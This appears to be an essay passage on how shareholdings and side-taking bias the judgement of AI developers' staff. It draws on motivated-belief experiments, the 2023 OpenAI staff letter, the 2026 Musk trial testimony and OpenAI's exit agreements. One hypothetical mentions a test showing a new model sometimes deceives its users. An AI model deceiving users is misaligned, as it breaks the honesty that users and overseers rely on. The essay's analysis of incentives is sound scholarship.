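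Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020), in *Bribing the Self*, found clearer signs that money can affect judgement. Advisers in their experiments recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a bonus for recommending a particular one. Those who learned about the bonus before judging the investments recommended the investment with the bonus more often than those who judged first. Both groups could have earned the bonus by lying, but advisers who had already formed an opinion would have had to knowingly go against it. The others could let the bonus influence their opinion as they formed it.

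Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, let people choose between conditions that made it harder or easier to distort their beliefs. Across experiments with more than 9,000 participants, about 30% preferred conditions that made it harder, and over 40% preferred ones that made it easier. So some people will protect their judgement if they get the chance, but we shouldn't assume that most will.

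Practice in arguing both sides does not seem to fully protect people from persuading themselves. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions, where organisers assign experienced debaters to a side at random. The debaters came to see the facts as more favourable to their side and grew more confident in its position. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

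### Giving people shares

Unlike those experiments, *Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2019) involved shares. Jha and Shayo randomly assigned 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters to a control group of 309 or a treatment group of 1,036. About six weeks before the general election of March 2015, each member of the treatment group got about $50 or $100 in assets or in vouchers to buy them. The assets tracked Israeli or Palestinian share prices, such as those of a bank or a telephone company. Participants could trade up to a tenth of their holdings each week, and lost that tenth if they didn't enter a decision.

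Jha and Shayo put the political questions in separate surveys so that participants wouldn't try to give the answers the researchers wanted. This seems to have worked, since only one participant mentioned the election when asked what the study could teach researchers.

In Israel, the left and right divide mainly over the conflict with the Palestinians, and the left favours restarting peace talks. The left won 30.9% of the votes in the treatment group and 24.8% in the control group, while the right won 31.2% and 35.8% respectively. These figures count everyone who was offered assets, including the roughly one-fifth who never took them up. After adjustment for past votes and personal background, the left's gain was 6 points and the right's loss was 4.4 points, though the second figure is less certain (p = 0.066). When Jha and Shayo reached 943 of the participants a year later, those in the treatment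 group were still about 5 points more likely to say they would vote for the left.

Self-interest seems an unlikely explanation, even though progress towards peace tends to raise share prices in both places, because the sums were tiny. During the experiment, a change in the polls that pointed to a 1% rise in the right's vote was associated with a 1.59% fall in the Israeli shares, or $1.59 on a $100 portfolio. No single voter could have moved the result by anything close to 1%. Jha and Shayo also cashed out a third of the treatment group the weekend before the election, so these people had nothing from the experiment left to protect when they voted. Their votes shifted at least as much as those of the rest of the group.

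Receiving assets seems to have changed how people thought about the conflict. Recipients followed the financial press more closely and predicted larger gains for Israel's economy from a peace agreement, though they didn't expect to be better off themselves. Their higher forecasts for the economy, together with a greater tendency to put economic issues first, account for about 30% of the increase in support for peace initiatives. Jha and Shayo describe this part of their analysis as exploratory, and most of the effect remains unexplained.

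In *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (2021), Margalit and Shayo reported a similar experiment in England, this time asking about economic values. According to their 2017 draft, *How do Markets Shape Preferences?*, 1,560 of the 2,703 participants received £50 to invest in real companies' shares over six weeks. Another 311 invested imaginary money in the same shares, 312 invested real money in assets that followed the ratings of American baseball teams, and the remaining 520 did not invest.

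The researchers combined answers about inequality, redistribution, fairness and luck into an index on which higher scores are more right-wing. Labour voters averaged −0.44 before the experiment and Conservative voters 0.59, a gap of 1.03. The offer of real shares moved people 0.119 to the right, or

0.119 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 12% of the gap.

VoxEU's *How financial markets shape social values and political views* reports estimates from 11% to 14%, depending on the method, and finds that the shift largely persisted a year later. People given real shares were also about 7.5 percentage points more likely to support letting workers invest their national insurance savings in the stock market, but their views on unemployment assistance didn't change.

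Margalit and Shayo found no significant effect of imaginary money or baseball assets, and concluded that shifting people's values takes both a real stake and real companies. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The estimate for imaginary money was 0.051 (standard error 0.075), which is 0.068 below the estimate for real shares. The group given imaginary money was so small that imaginary money could have worked nearly as well as real money.

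The two experiments moved participants to the left on peace in Israel and to the right on economics in England. Both shifts were towards policies that suit investors, though most participants stood to gain very little personally. Owning shares seems to have made them see politics more as investors do.

Later work suggests that such changes needn't be selfish. In a 2023 working paper summarised in National Affairs' *Market exposure*, Jha, Shayo and Weiss argue that the opportunity to trade in broad markets can make people more trusting of others. In *Markets and morality*, Chen and Reinhart (2025) randomly assigned workers in several countries to different kinds of pay. In the poorer countries, paying workers by their rank against each other strengthened their commitment to moral rules, especially rules about how to treat outsiders.

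### How a stake becomes a belief

Suppose a test shows that a new model sometimes deceives its users, and an employee who holds shares has to decide whether this is serious enough to delay the release. Her shares may lead her to believe that it isn't, without her ever lying.

She might begin by noticing some facts more than others. She remembers that the test was artificial and that a rival has released a similar model, but doesn't think to ask how often the deception would occur among millions of users. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias in their lawsuit experiments to this kind of selective evaluation. Redirecting people's attention can reduce this bias. When Babcock and colleagues asked MBA students to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating, the average gap between the two sides' predictions fell from $21,783 to $4,676.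 The share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%, although these figures are rough because there were only 49 pairs.

An employee with a financial stake might apply a stricter standard to unwelcome evidence, for example by accepting a reassuring test result but wanting an alarming one repeated. In Hippel and Hoeppner's replication, how people weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for the effect of knowing their side early. Research described by Medical Xpress (2012) suggests that doctors and financial planners do something similar when they judge rules for their own profession. George Loewenstein, one of the researchers, got the idea after hearing objections to a hospital's new conflict-of-interest policy and wondering whether they would sound as ridiculous if they were about another field. Researchers could test AI staff in the same way by showing them a proposed rule for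 AI and a matching rule for drug companies.

Then she has to defend the release to colleagues, journalists and job candidates. Each time she makes the case, it comes to mind more easily. The debaters' experience suggests that she will also find it more convincing, and by the end she could sincerely believe it.

Someone with a financial stake is unlikely to notice how far it has shifted their beliefs. The agents in the company-sale experiment knew that their role had affected them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their private valuations by an average of $0.13 million, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the phrase "moral seduction" in explaining why professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised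 them.

### Doctors, and whether it helps to disclose

Studies of doctors provide evidence from real careers, though without random assignment. *Are Financial Payments From the Pharmaceutical Industry Associated With Physician Prescribing?* (Mitchell et al., 2021) reviewed 36 studies. In 30 of them, every analysis linked payments from drug companies to more prescribing of the companies' drugs or to costlier prescribing. The other six had mixed results. *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong et al., 2016) found that even a single meal, usually worth less than $20, was associated with more prescribing of the drug being promoted.

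Companies may buy lunch for doctors who already like their drug, but some of the studies in the review found that prescribing rose after the payments, which makes this less likely to be the full explanation. It also seems unlikely that many doctors would knowingly prescribe a drug in exchange for a meal. The meal probably leaves them with a good feeling about the company and a fresh memory of its drug.

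The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it so that people can make allowances. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants saw a jar of coins only from a distance and guessed its value with help from advisers who had examined it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When they had to disclose this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24, and the participants didn't discount it enough.

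The abstract, as Decision Science News quotes it, suggests that disclosure makes advisers feel "morally licensed" to exaggerate. Moral licensing is the tendency to allow oneself worse conduct after a good deed, here the disclosure. The evidence for moral licensing in general is mixed. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) found a modest average effect that was larger in published studies than in unpublished ones, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* gives a simpler explanation for why listeners discount the advice too little, which is that people find it hard to undo the influence of bad advice once they have heard it.

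Disclosure works better when advisers can refuse the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers were more likely to avoid a conflict if they would have to disclose it. An AI developer's staff could in principle avoid a conflict by turning down equity, if their employer offered cash instead.

Carlsmith's public admission that his Anthropic shares would create a conflict of interest is useful to his readers, but it probably doesn't protect his judgement. Babcock and her co-authors told participants in the lawsuit experiment about the bias, but this didn't reduce it. Participants expected their opponent to be biased and thought they were immune themselves. An employee who wants to guard against the bias would do better to write down, before a model is tested, which results would make her oppose its release. To support release despite those results, she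 would then have to knowingly contradict herself, like the advisers who judged the investments first.

### From $50 to several million

The effect of a financial stake can't keep growing in proportion to its size. If $50 can move an election vote by 5 points, $1,000 would then move every voter. The result therefore doesn't imply that an AI researcher with $5 million in shares is hopelessly biased. In Israel, $50 had almost as much effect as $100. If shares work mainly by directing people's attention to the economy, the first few may produce most of the effect, and AI staff already spend all day thinking about their industry. The effects in Israel also tended to be larger among people who hadn't traded recently, which again suggests that people who already know the subject learn less from owning shares.

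Larger stakes could still change beliefs in other ways. Jha and Shayo say their results don't rule out a direct effect of self-interest when more money is involved. A person whose shares would pay for her house and her children's education has reasons to favor a particular conclusion, and someone with £50 of Rolls-Royce shares does not have those reasons. Rising prices may matter too, and few assets have risen like early shares in AI developers. In Israel, votes moved more among people whose assets had done well, although in England performance made little difference.

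Another limitation is that neither share experiment tested a stake like shares in a single AI developer. Most of the assets in the Israeli experiment were market indices or ordinary companies that stood to gain from peace. Jha and Shayo expected large stakes in companies that profit from conflict to have a weaker effect on support for peace. By the same reasoning, a diversified fund might make its holder worry about an AI disaster, which would hurt the whole economy, while shares in one AI developer give the holder more reason to care about that company's lead over its rivals.

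AI staff also choose their employer, whereas these experiments deliberately gave participants no choice. An Anthropic employee who believes that careful companies should build powerful AI may have believed it for years before she had any shares, so comparing her with a sceptical professor tells us little about how the shares affected her views. It would be more informative to compare her views before and after her holding grew, or to compare colleagues who joined with similar views but got very different share grants.

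People who choose their side can still be biased towards it, though. In *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995), only participants assigned a role they had extensive experience of were too optimistic about the likely outcome. *More Than a Feelin'*, a law journal article, cites research in which psychological experts who believed the prosecution had hired them gave criminal defendants higher risk scores. If anything, a few years in a job may affect a person's judgement more than a short laboratory experiment does.

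Much of this evidence concerns belonging to a side rather than having money at stake, so it also applies to people who own no shares, such as someone at a charity that raises money by warning about AI or a consultant who advises companies to ignore those warnings. Equity may add to this bias, but nobody has measured how much, and taking away the shares would not remove the rest.

Like the auditors' problems, questions such as "Are our safeguards good enough?" and "Would our rivals be worse?" have no clear answer, so AI staff can easily believe what suits them. Their judgment may be more reliable on whether a model produced working instructions for a weapon.

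### Alarm as advertising

Many shareholders in AI developers say that AI could kill everyone, which seems odd if a stake pushes people towards convenient beliefs. Some critics reply that this belief is convenient, because a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, and investors will pay for a powerful product. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats and feeds on hype about a technology. Critics add that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present complaints, such as the use of copyrighted work, and that established companies may welcome safety rules that small rivals can't afford to follow.

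In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would hold back the full version of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, for fear of misuse. Newspapers around the world covered the decision, and OpenAI released the full model nine months later. The episode surely made the company better known, but it is also consistent with the staff having been honestly worried, waited to see whether people misused the smaller versions, and changed their minds.

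The theory that AI staff generally sound the alarm as a form of advertising doesn't fit some of the facts. Meta has as much reason as other developers to make its models sound powerful, yet it has put much less emphasis on catastrophe. The nuclear industry also sells something that is dangerous because it is powerful, but it has spent decades telling the public that its plants are safe. Warnings might attract investors and recruits, but they may also lead the public to demand regulation and customers to go elsewhere, and a company can't easily choose who hears them.

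Many people also gave the same warning when they had nothing to sell. Much of Anthropic's early staff came from a community that had worried about AI for years before Anthropic shares existed. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and so did academics who had no stake in any of those companies. Some of these academics had built their careers on AI and might have liked hearing that it was important, but that is a much weaker motive than several million dollars.

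The theory explains which warnings a company repeats better than it explains why its employees believe them. A publicity department can choose alarming remarks that make the product sound impressive, whatever the researcher meant by them. It has less use for a warning that describes a specific fault in a model on sale or calls for a rule that would delay the company's next release. Carlsmith's statement that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely would also make poor advertising.

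## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

In November 2023, the directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI had put a non-profit in charge so that somebody could place the mission ahead of profit, but nearly all the staff sided with Altman against it. Their response gives some indication of what staff would do if caution threatened the company itself, which public warnings don't show.

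### Five days in November

The directors dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid", as Mathews (2023) reports in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*. They also removed Greg Brockman, a co-founder and OpenAI's president, from the board. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed. On Sunday night the directors turned down calls to bring Altman back and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch who had long argued for more caution about AI. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI unit.

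Staff responded on Monday with a letter telling the directors that they "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". Signers threatened to move to Microsoft, which had promised jobs for all of them, unless the whole board resigned, reinstated Altman and Brockman, and appointed two new independent directors. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, who had helped to remove Altman.

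Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board. Bret Taylor became chairman. Staff had suggested him as a new director in a passage quoted in Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). A third director, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat, but staff didn't carry out their threat to quit.

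### The $86 billion share sale

When the board acted, OpenAI's employees were weeks away from a large payout. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading a tender offer for their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The offer was due to end in early December, and Fortune (2023) reported that the money had not yet arrived. A sale in April had valued OpenAI at $29 billion, so a stake worth $1 million at the April price would have sold for nearly $3 million.

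Thrive went ahead with the share sale assuming that Altman would come back, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information that they expected the sale to collapse or the price to fall. By that night the sale looked safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman back. Anyone following the news could therefore see, before the letter appeared, that the sale depended on his return.

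SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip and AI industries, predicted that Microsoft would give staff who moved there its own shares to replace their lost OpenAI stakes, in packages of more than $10 million for people with several years at OpenAI. But this was an analyst's guess, and the new shares would have vested over years, whereas Thrive was offering cash. For most staff shareholders, the best result was for the threat to leave to work without their having to carry it out. This happened, and the share sale went through early in 2024.

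### Reasons to sign

The simplest explanation is that staff were defending their shares. It fits the timing and the lopsided result. But it has the free-rider problem described earlier. Suppose an employee planned to sell $1 million of shares and her signature raised the chance of saving the sale by one in ten thousand. Signing was then worth

$1 million × 1/10,000 = $100

to her. That is a small reward for publicly threatening to resign. The calculation is different for a senior researcher whose name would bring in fifty others, so the sale gave the people with the most shares and influence a better reason to organise the letter than it gave the average employee to sign it.

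Loyalty to Altman probably mattered too. Before the letter came out, many employees posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on X, and Altman replied to several with hearts.

Staff could also have been angry at how the directors behaved. The dismissal surprised them, and they learned almost nothing from the phrase "consistently candid". An employee who had no shares and no particular affection for Altman might still have concluded that people who sack a chief executive without explaining why shouldn't be running a company. A detailed public explanation would have led to far fewer signatures if this was the main reason staff signed, but would have made little difference if the main reason was their shares.

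Some signers may have believed that the company had to stay intact for the mission to succeed. In the letter, staff complained that the directors had told OpenAI's managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The directors' position was defensible, since OpenAI's charter puts its duty to humanity first. But a researcher who thought OpenAI more careful than its rivals could reasonably expect its collapse to make AI more dangerous.

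The threat to join Microsoft fits this reading poorly. Microsoft had no non-profit board above it and no charter like OpenAI's, so staff who carried out the threat would have moved to a company with fewer of the protections they said they valued. The best reply is that they never expected to go. They may also have thought that the talent was leaving with Altman anyway, and that safety researchers could do more good by going too.

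The letter fits two of the predictions drawn from theories of the professional class. Staff with large shareholdings sided with the investors, and they made a threat before resorting to open conflict, as Gouldner would have expected. Their target was also a small group of mostly outside directors with power over them, but they asked for new independent directors, so they were not rejecting outside control altogether.

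### Preference falsification

Some of the 747 signatories may not have wanted Altman back. Social pressure can lead people to publicly express views they don't privately hold, which the economist Timur Kuran named "preference falsification". He used the idea to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe seemed to have solid support until shortly before they fell. People who disliked the government couldn't tell how many others did, because the others were also hiding their views.

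A small change in private opinion can have a large effect on what people do in public. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave an example in 1978 that works well for a letter. In a group of 100 colleagues, the first will sign whatever happens, the second will sign once one other person has, the third once two others have, and so on, so all 100 sign. If the second colleague instead waits for two signatures, only the first person signs, even though the group's opinions are almost the same as before.

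The 747 signatures don't show how many people felt strongly. Someone who waited for others to sign first may not have been afraid. An engineer who knew little about the board might sign after seeing the names of colleagues who knew more, out of ordinary trust in their judgement. Her signature would be preference falsification only if she privately disagreed with the letter.

OpenAI's staff had reasons to worry about not signing the letter. Once most people had signed, it was easy to see who had not supported a boss who might be about to return. Suppose our employee saw a 1% chance that holding out would eventually cost her $1 million in unvested shares. Her expected loss would be $10,000, a hundred times what her signature was worth to her through the share sale. The Irish Times reports that staff pressed Sutskever, the chief scientist, over the weekend to change sides, so they may have pressed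 junior colleagues too. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley later testified that she and other directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". That is second-hand, and Altman's opponents had a motive to believe it.

After the letter became public, a researcher quoted in The Guardian wrote that everyone at OpenAI was united and that it was "not a civil war". He may have been right, but people would write the same thing in a company where dissenters kept quiet. A secret ballot would have been much better evidence, and so would a record of who signed in the first hour, before many colleagues had signed.

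### Why a signature tells us so little

Evidence separates two explanations only if one of them makes it more likely than the other. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 90% of staff who cared mainly about the mission would have signed, and 95% of those who cared mainly about their shares. If we began by thinking an employee equally likely to be either, her signature should raise our estimate that she cared mainly about her shares to

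0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%.

We learn almost nothing about someone's motives from the fact that they signed. On the same figures, not signing doubles the odds that a person cared mainly about the mission, since 10% of that group held out and only 5% of the other group did. But only about two dozen people held out, and some of them may have been on holiday.

The percentages are close because values, shares, jobs and friendships all gave people reasons to sign. An employee could believe that OpenAI was good for the world, want her $3 million, like her manager and be furious with the directors, and sign without having to find out which mattered most to her. The letter is weaker proof that the staff put money before the mission than critics often suggest, because the board had not first convinced them that keeping Altman was dangerous.

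### What signers said under oath

More information came out through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a money-making business. Musk was not a neutral party, because he also owns a competing AI developer, xAI. The trial was held in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

Sutskever confirmed in court that in 2023 he wrote a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he had been thinking about these concerns for about a year before Altman's dismissal. He said he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026).

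Sutskever's is the closest recorded case to preference falsification. He signed the letter demanding Altman's return shortly after writing that Altman was a habitual liar. By his own account, he signed because he had decided that OpenAI under Altman was better than no OpenAI, and he was not pretending to trust Altman.

He also had a great deal of money at stake. In 2026 he held shares worth about $7 billion, at a company valuation of $850 billion, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026). If his slice of the company was the same size in 2023, it was worth roughly

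$7 billion × (86 ÷ 850) ≈ $700 million

at the price Thrive was offering. This is a rough figure, since OpenAI has issued new shares and changed its structure since then. Anyone who thinks he signed to protect his shares has to explain why he voted for the dismissal that endangered them. Perhaps he didn't foresee the danger. But his vote is better evidence of conviction than his signature is of greed, because the vote went against his financial interest and the signature fitted several motives at once.

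Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, also signed. She testified that Altman had undermined her and set executives against each other, yet she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller explanation. She feared "the company completely blowing up" (Bensinger and Babu, 2026). Her testimony and Sutskever's suggest that not everyone who signed admired Altman. This makes it more plausible that people signed to save the company, but it doesn't show whether she and Sutskever wanted to save its mission, its value or their friends' work.

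Both were also senior executives describing their conduct two and a half years later. Most signers were not executives and had not seen the memo. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, is closer to an ordinary employee. She testified that after Altman's return she worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. She stayed about another year and left when OpenAI broke up her team and she saw no suitable work elsewhere in the company. Since 97% of staff signed, either very few people shared her worry at the time or some who shared it signed anyway.

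### Brockman's diary

The trial also made Brockman's diary public. In 2017, while the founders were arguing with Musk over who would control a possible for-profit company, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" According to Fortune (2026), he added that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics". By the time of the trial, his stake was worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer asked him why he hadn't given most of it to OpenAI's non-profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

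In another entry from 2017, written after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit, Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to this. He thought it would have been a lie if they changed the structure three months later. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* says he called the non-profit mission "a lie", which leaves out the condition. Musk's side could argue that Brockman knew he was misleading a donor. But he may have been uncomfortable about a promise he might not keep, since a man with no scruples would have had less reason to write that down.

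A diary can show a gap between what people say in public and what they think. Strategic framing predicts such a gap, and public statements can't reveal it, because a good liar and an honest person may say the same thing. The entry about $1 billion shows that Brockman was thinking about personal wealth while he was helping to decide the future of a charity, but not that he cared only about wealth, since he was also thinking about who would control the technology. Diary excerpts can also mislead, because lawyers choose the most damaging lines and people use diaries to try out thoughts they later reject.

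Private writing is much less useful for distinguishing sincere commitment from motivated belief, because someone who has persuaded himself that his company's success is good for humanity will write this in his diary too.

The diary is evidence about Brockman, not about the people who signed the letter six years later. He was a founder negotiating the company's structure and his own share of it. Most of the signers joined after those decisions and had no say in them. Equivalent evidence about staff would compare the messages they sent to friends and family on the weekend of the dismissal with what they posted on X.

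### The verdict

No court has decided whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed its mission. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its verdict, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The verdict form instructed jurors to stop if they found the claims late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*.

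Musk said he would appeal. Other claims in the case, mostly about competition, are still open, so he asked the judge for an early final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal at once. In July the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle the open claims. By 10 August she had not granted the early judgment, and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still described the appeal as something Musk had said he would do. The March 2027 trial it reports is for a separate antitrust case in Texas.

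### Former employees against the restructuring

In April 2025, a year before the trial in Musk's lawsuit, Campbell and eleven other former employees asked the court to accept a brief opposing OpenAI's plan to end the non-profit's control of the business. They argued that the plan would violate the mission and betray people who had joined because of it, according to NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*. OpenAI replied that the non-profit would remain and that it was adopting the same legal form as Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked. The judge refused the brief because its factual claims didn't help with the legal questions before her. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control after all.

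One signer, Todor Markov, called OpenAI's charter a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff. He also accused Altman of lying to employees about the company's exit contracts. Markov told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won.

If so, he spoke even though his OpenAI shares gave him a reason to stay silent. This makes the brief better evidence of conviction than the 2023 letter, at least in his case. But Markov was working at Anthropic by then, and a setback for OpenAI could help his new employer and any shares he had in it. His expected loss was also smaller than his savings, because a brief from former staff was unlikely to decide the lawsuit. Goldman doesn't report what the other eleven held.

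Most of the twelve had worked on AI safety or policy, so they don't represent OpenAI's staff any more than Brockman does. Criticising OpenAI could also earn them respect among people who worry about AI, including possible employers. But they no longer needed OpenAI's managers to like them, and they had little to gain from appearing to side with Musk. The pressures on them were different enough from those of November 2023 that their brief, unlike the letter, is evidence that some people who had helped to build OpenAI were willing to oppose it in public, at least one of them while his savings were still invested in it.

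## OpenAI's exit agreements and silence among former staff

By the time the twelve former employees filed their brief in April 2025, OpenAI had promised not to cancel anyone's shares for criticising it, but a year earlier departing staff had good reason to fear that it would. Piper (2024) revealed in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that they had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or risk losing equity they had already earned. This changes how we should read what former staff had said about the company until then, and what they had left out.

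### How the contract worked

Employees accepted the first part of the arrangement when they received their equity, often years before they thought of leaving. OpenAI gave staff units in its profits instead of ordinary shares, and the terms required a former employee to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose all her vested units. Lawyers commonly use that phrase for an agreement to drop legal claims, so even someone who read the terms closely might not have been concerned.

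She saw the release itself only when she left. It banned her from criticising OpenAI for the rest of her life and from telling anyone that the ban existed. Vox followed up on 22 May 2024 with leaked documents, including two sets of exit papers that expired after seven days. When people asked for more time to find a lawyer, OpenAI's representatives resisted and reminded them that their equity was at stake.

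A contract normally requires each side to give the other something of value, which lawyers call consideration. Companies that want departing employees to keep quiet often offer severance pay in return. OpenAI instead offered to let them keep equity that had already vested. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

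One former employee refused to sign the exit agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its threat and told him he couldn't take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He might then have held very valuable equity for years without being able to sell any of it. The incorporation papers of the company that held the equity also gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell, and let it reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed.

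Most former employees gave in, according to Vox. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, was a rare exception.

The agreement gave former staff a much stronger reason to stay silent than the share price did, since one person's criticism would hardly move the price. Suppose a former employee had $2 million in vested units and saw a 5% chance that OpenAI would cancel them if she criticised it. Her expected loss from speaking would be $100,000.

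### OpenAI's reply and the argument over who knew

OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, even if they refused to sign. Within a week of the first article, it had apologised, dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and begun releasing former staff from it, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them. Vox welcomed this but pointed out that OpenAI had not yet ruled out excluding critics from share sales. A spokesperson said only that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change.

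Perhaps OpenAI would never have carried out the threat, but that made no difference to an employee who had seven days to decide and no way of knowing. The secrecy clause also made it harder for former staff to compare experiences, which might have shown them that nobody had lost anything.

Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and that it was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published a letter with Kwon's signature that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement, and Altman had signed the incorporation papers on 10 April 2023.

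Altman's signature shows that he could have known, but chief executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read. Kwon's position is harder to defend because the letter he signed spelled out the condition. Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, one of the twelve, later accused Altman in a court declaration of lying about "the extent of his knowledge and involvement". The judge refused the brief that the declaration supported.

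If the executives knew about the terms, their public promises of openness were strategic framing, since they were using departing staff's own equity to keep them quiet. If they didn't know, this is a clear case of decoupling, since OpenAI professed accountability while the people who handled departures worked from a contract that prevented it. Either way, we learn little about ordinary staff, many of whom seem to have learned of the terms from the news. Vox's sources described uproar inside the company, which suggests employees had expected better of OpenAI, though they also had their own equity to worry about.

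### Anthropic and Meta

In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had used non-disparagement agreements that people could not reveal. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the forum that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements, and that some agreements had been unclear about whether signers could mention those terms. He said that Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity and had been removing them since 1 June. He also said that anyone who had signed could say so, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

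The difference matters to the person leaving, because refusing Anthropic's terms meant giving up severance pay she had not yet received, while refusing OpenAI's might have meant losing most of her savings. It matters less to outsiders trying to learn from former staff, since in both cases they might be hearing only from people free to talk. Anthropic began its clean-up after the Vox articles, so it gets some credit for acting quickly but not for acting unprompted.

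Meta has gone further in enforcing such a clause, though not against AI staff. In March 2025 it persuaded an arbitrator to order Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, to stop promoting her critical memoir because of her severance agreement.

### What silence can and can't tell us

Suppose 100 people leave an AI developer, 40 of them seriously worried about safety and 60 satisfied. An exit agreement like OpenAI's stops all but four of the worried ones from speaking. It doesn't restrict praise, and half of the satisfied ones post a friendly farewell. An outsider who collects these statements will find 30 compliments and four complaints, so about 12% of the statements are critical, although 40% of the people who left were worried.

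Praise from a departing employee may reveal little about what they think of the company. When Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident it would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial", though he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying in a memo to the board the year before. He may have meant both, and people are often polite when they leave a job, with or without an exit agreement. The agreement didn't silence everyone. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with Sutskever, at first posted only "I resigned", but explained a few days later that he thought OpenAI had moved away from a culture focused on safety.

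Releasing former staff from the agreements can bias the sample of public statements the other way, toward critics. Former employees with a grievance have more reason to speak, and journalists are more likely to report a grievance than an uneventful few years at the company. People who leave over safety are also, almost by definition, more worried than those who stay. Counting only the critics who spoke after May 2024 would probably overestimate how worried the average employee was.

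The silence of former staff became somewhat better evidence that they had nothing serious to report once OpenAI had released them from their non-disparagement agreements. If dozens of former researchers knew of a specific, serious danger and no longer risked their equity by talking, we would expect a few to say so. But they still owed the company confidentiality, and many still held its shares and wanted to work in the same small industry, so some may have stayed silent despite having something to report.

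### Stock options and corporate fraud

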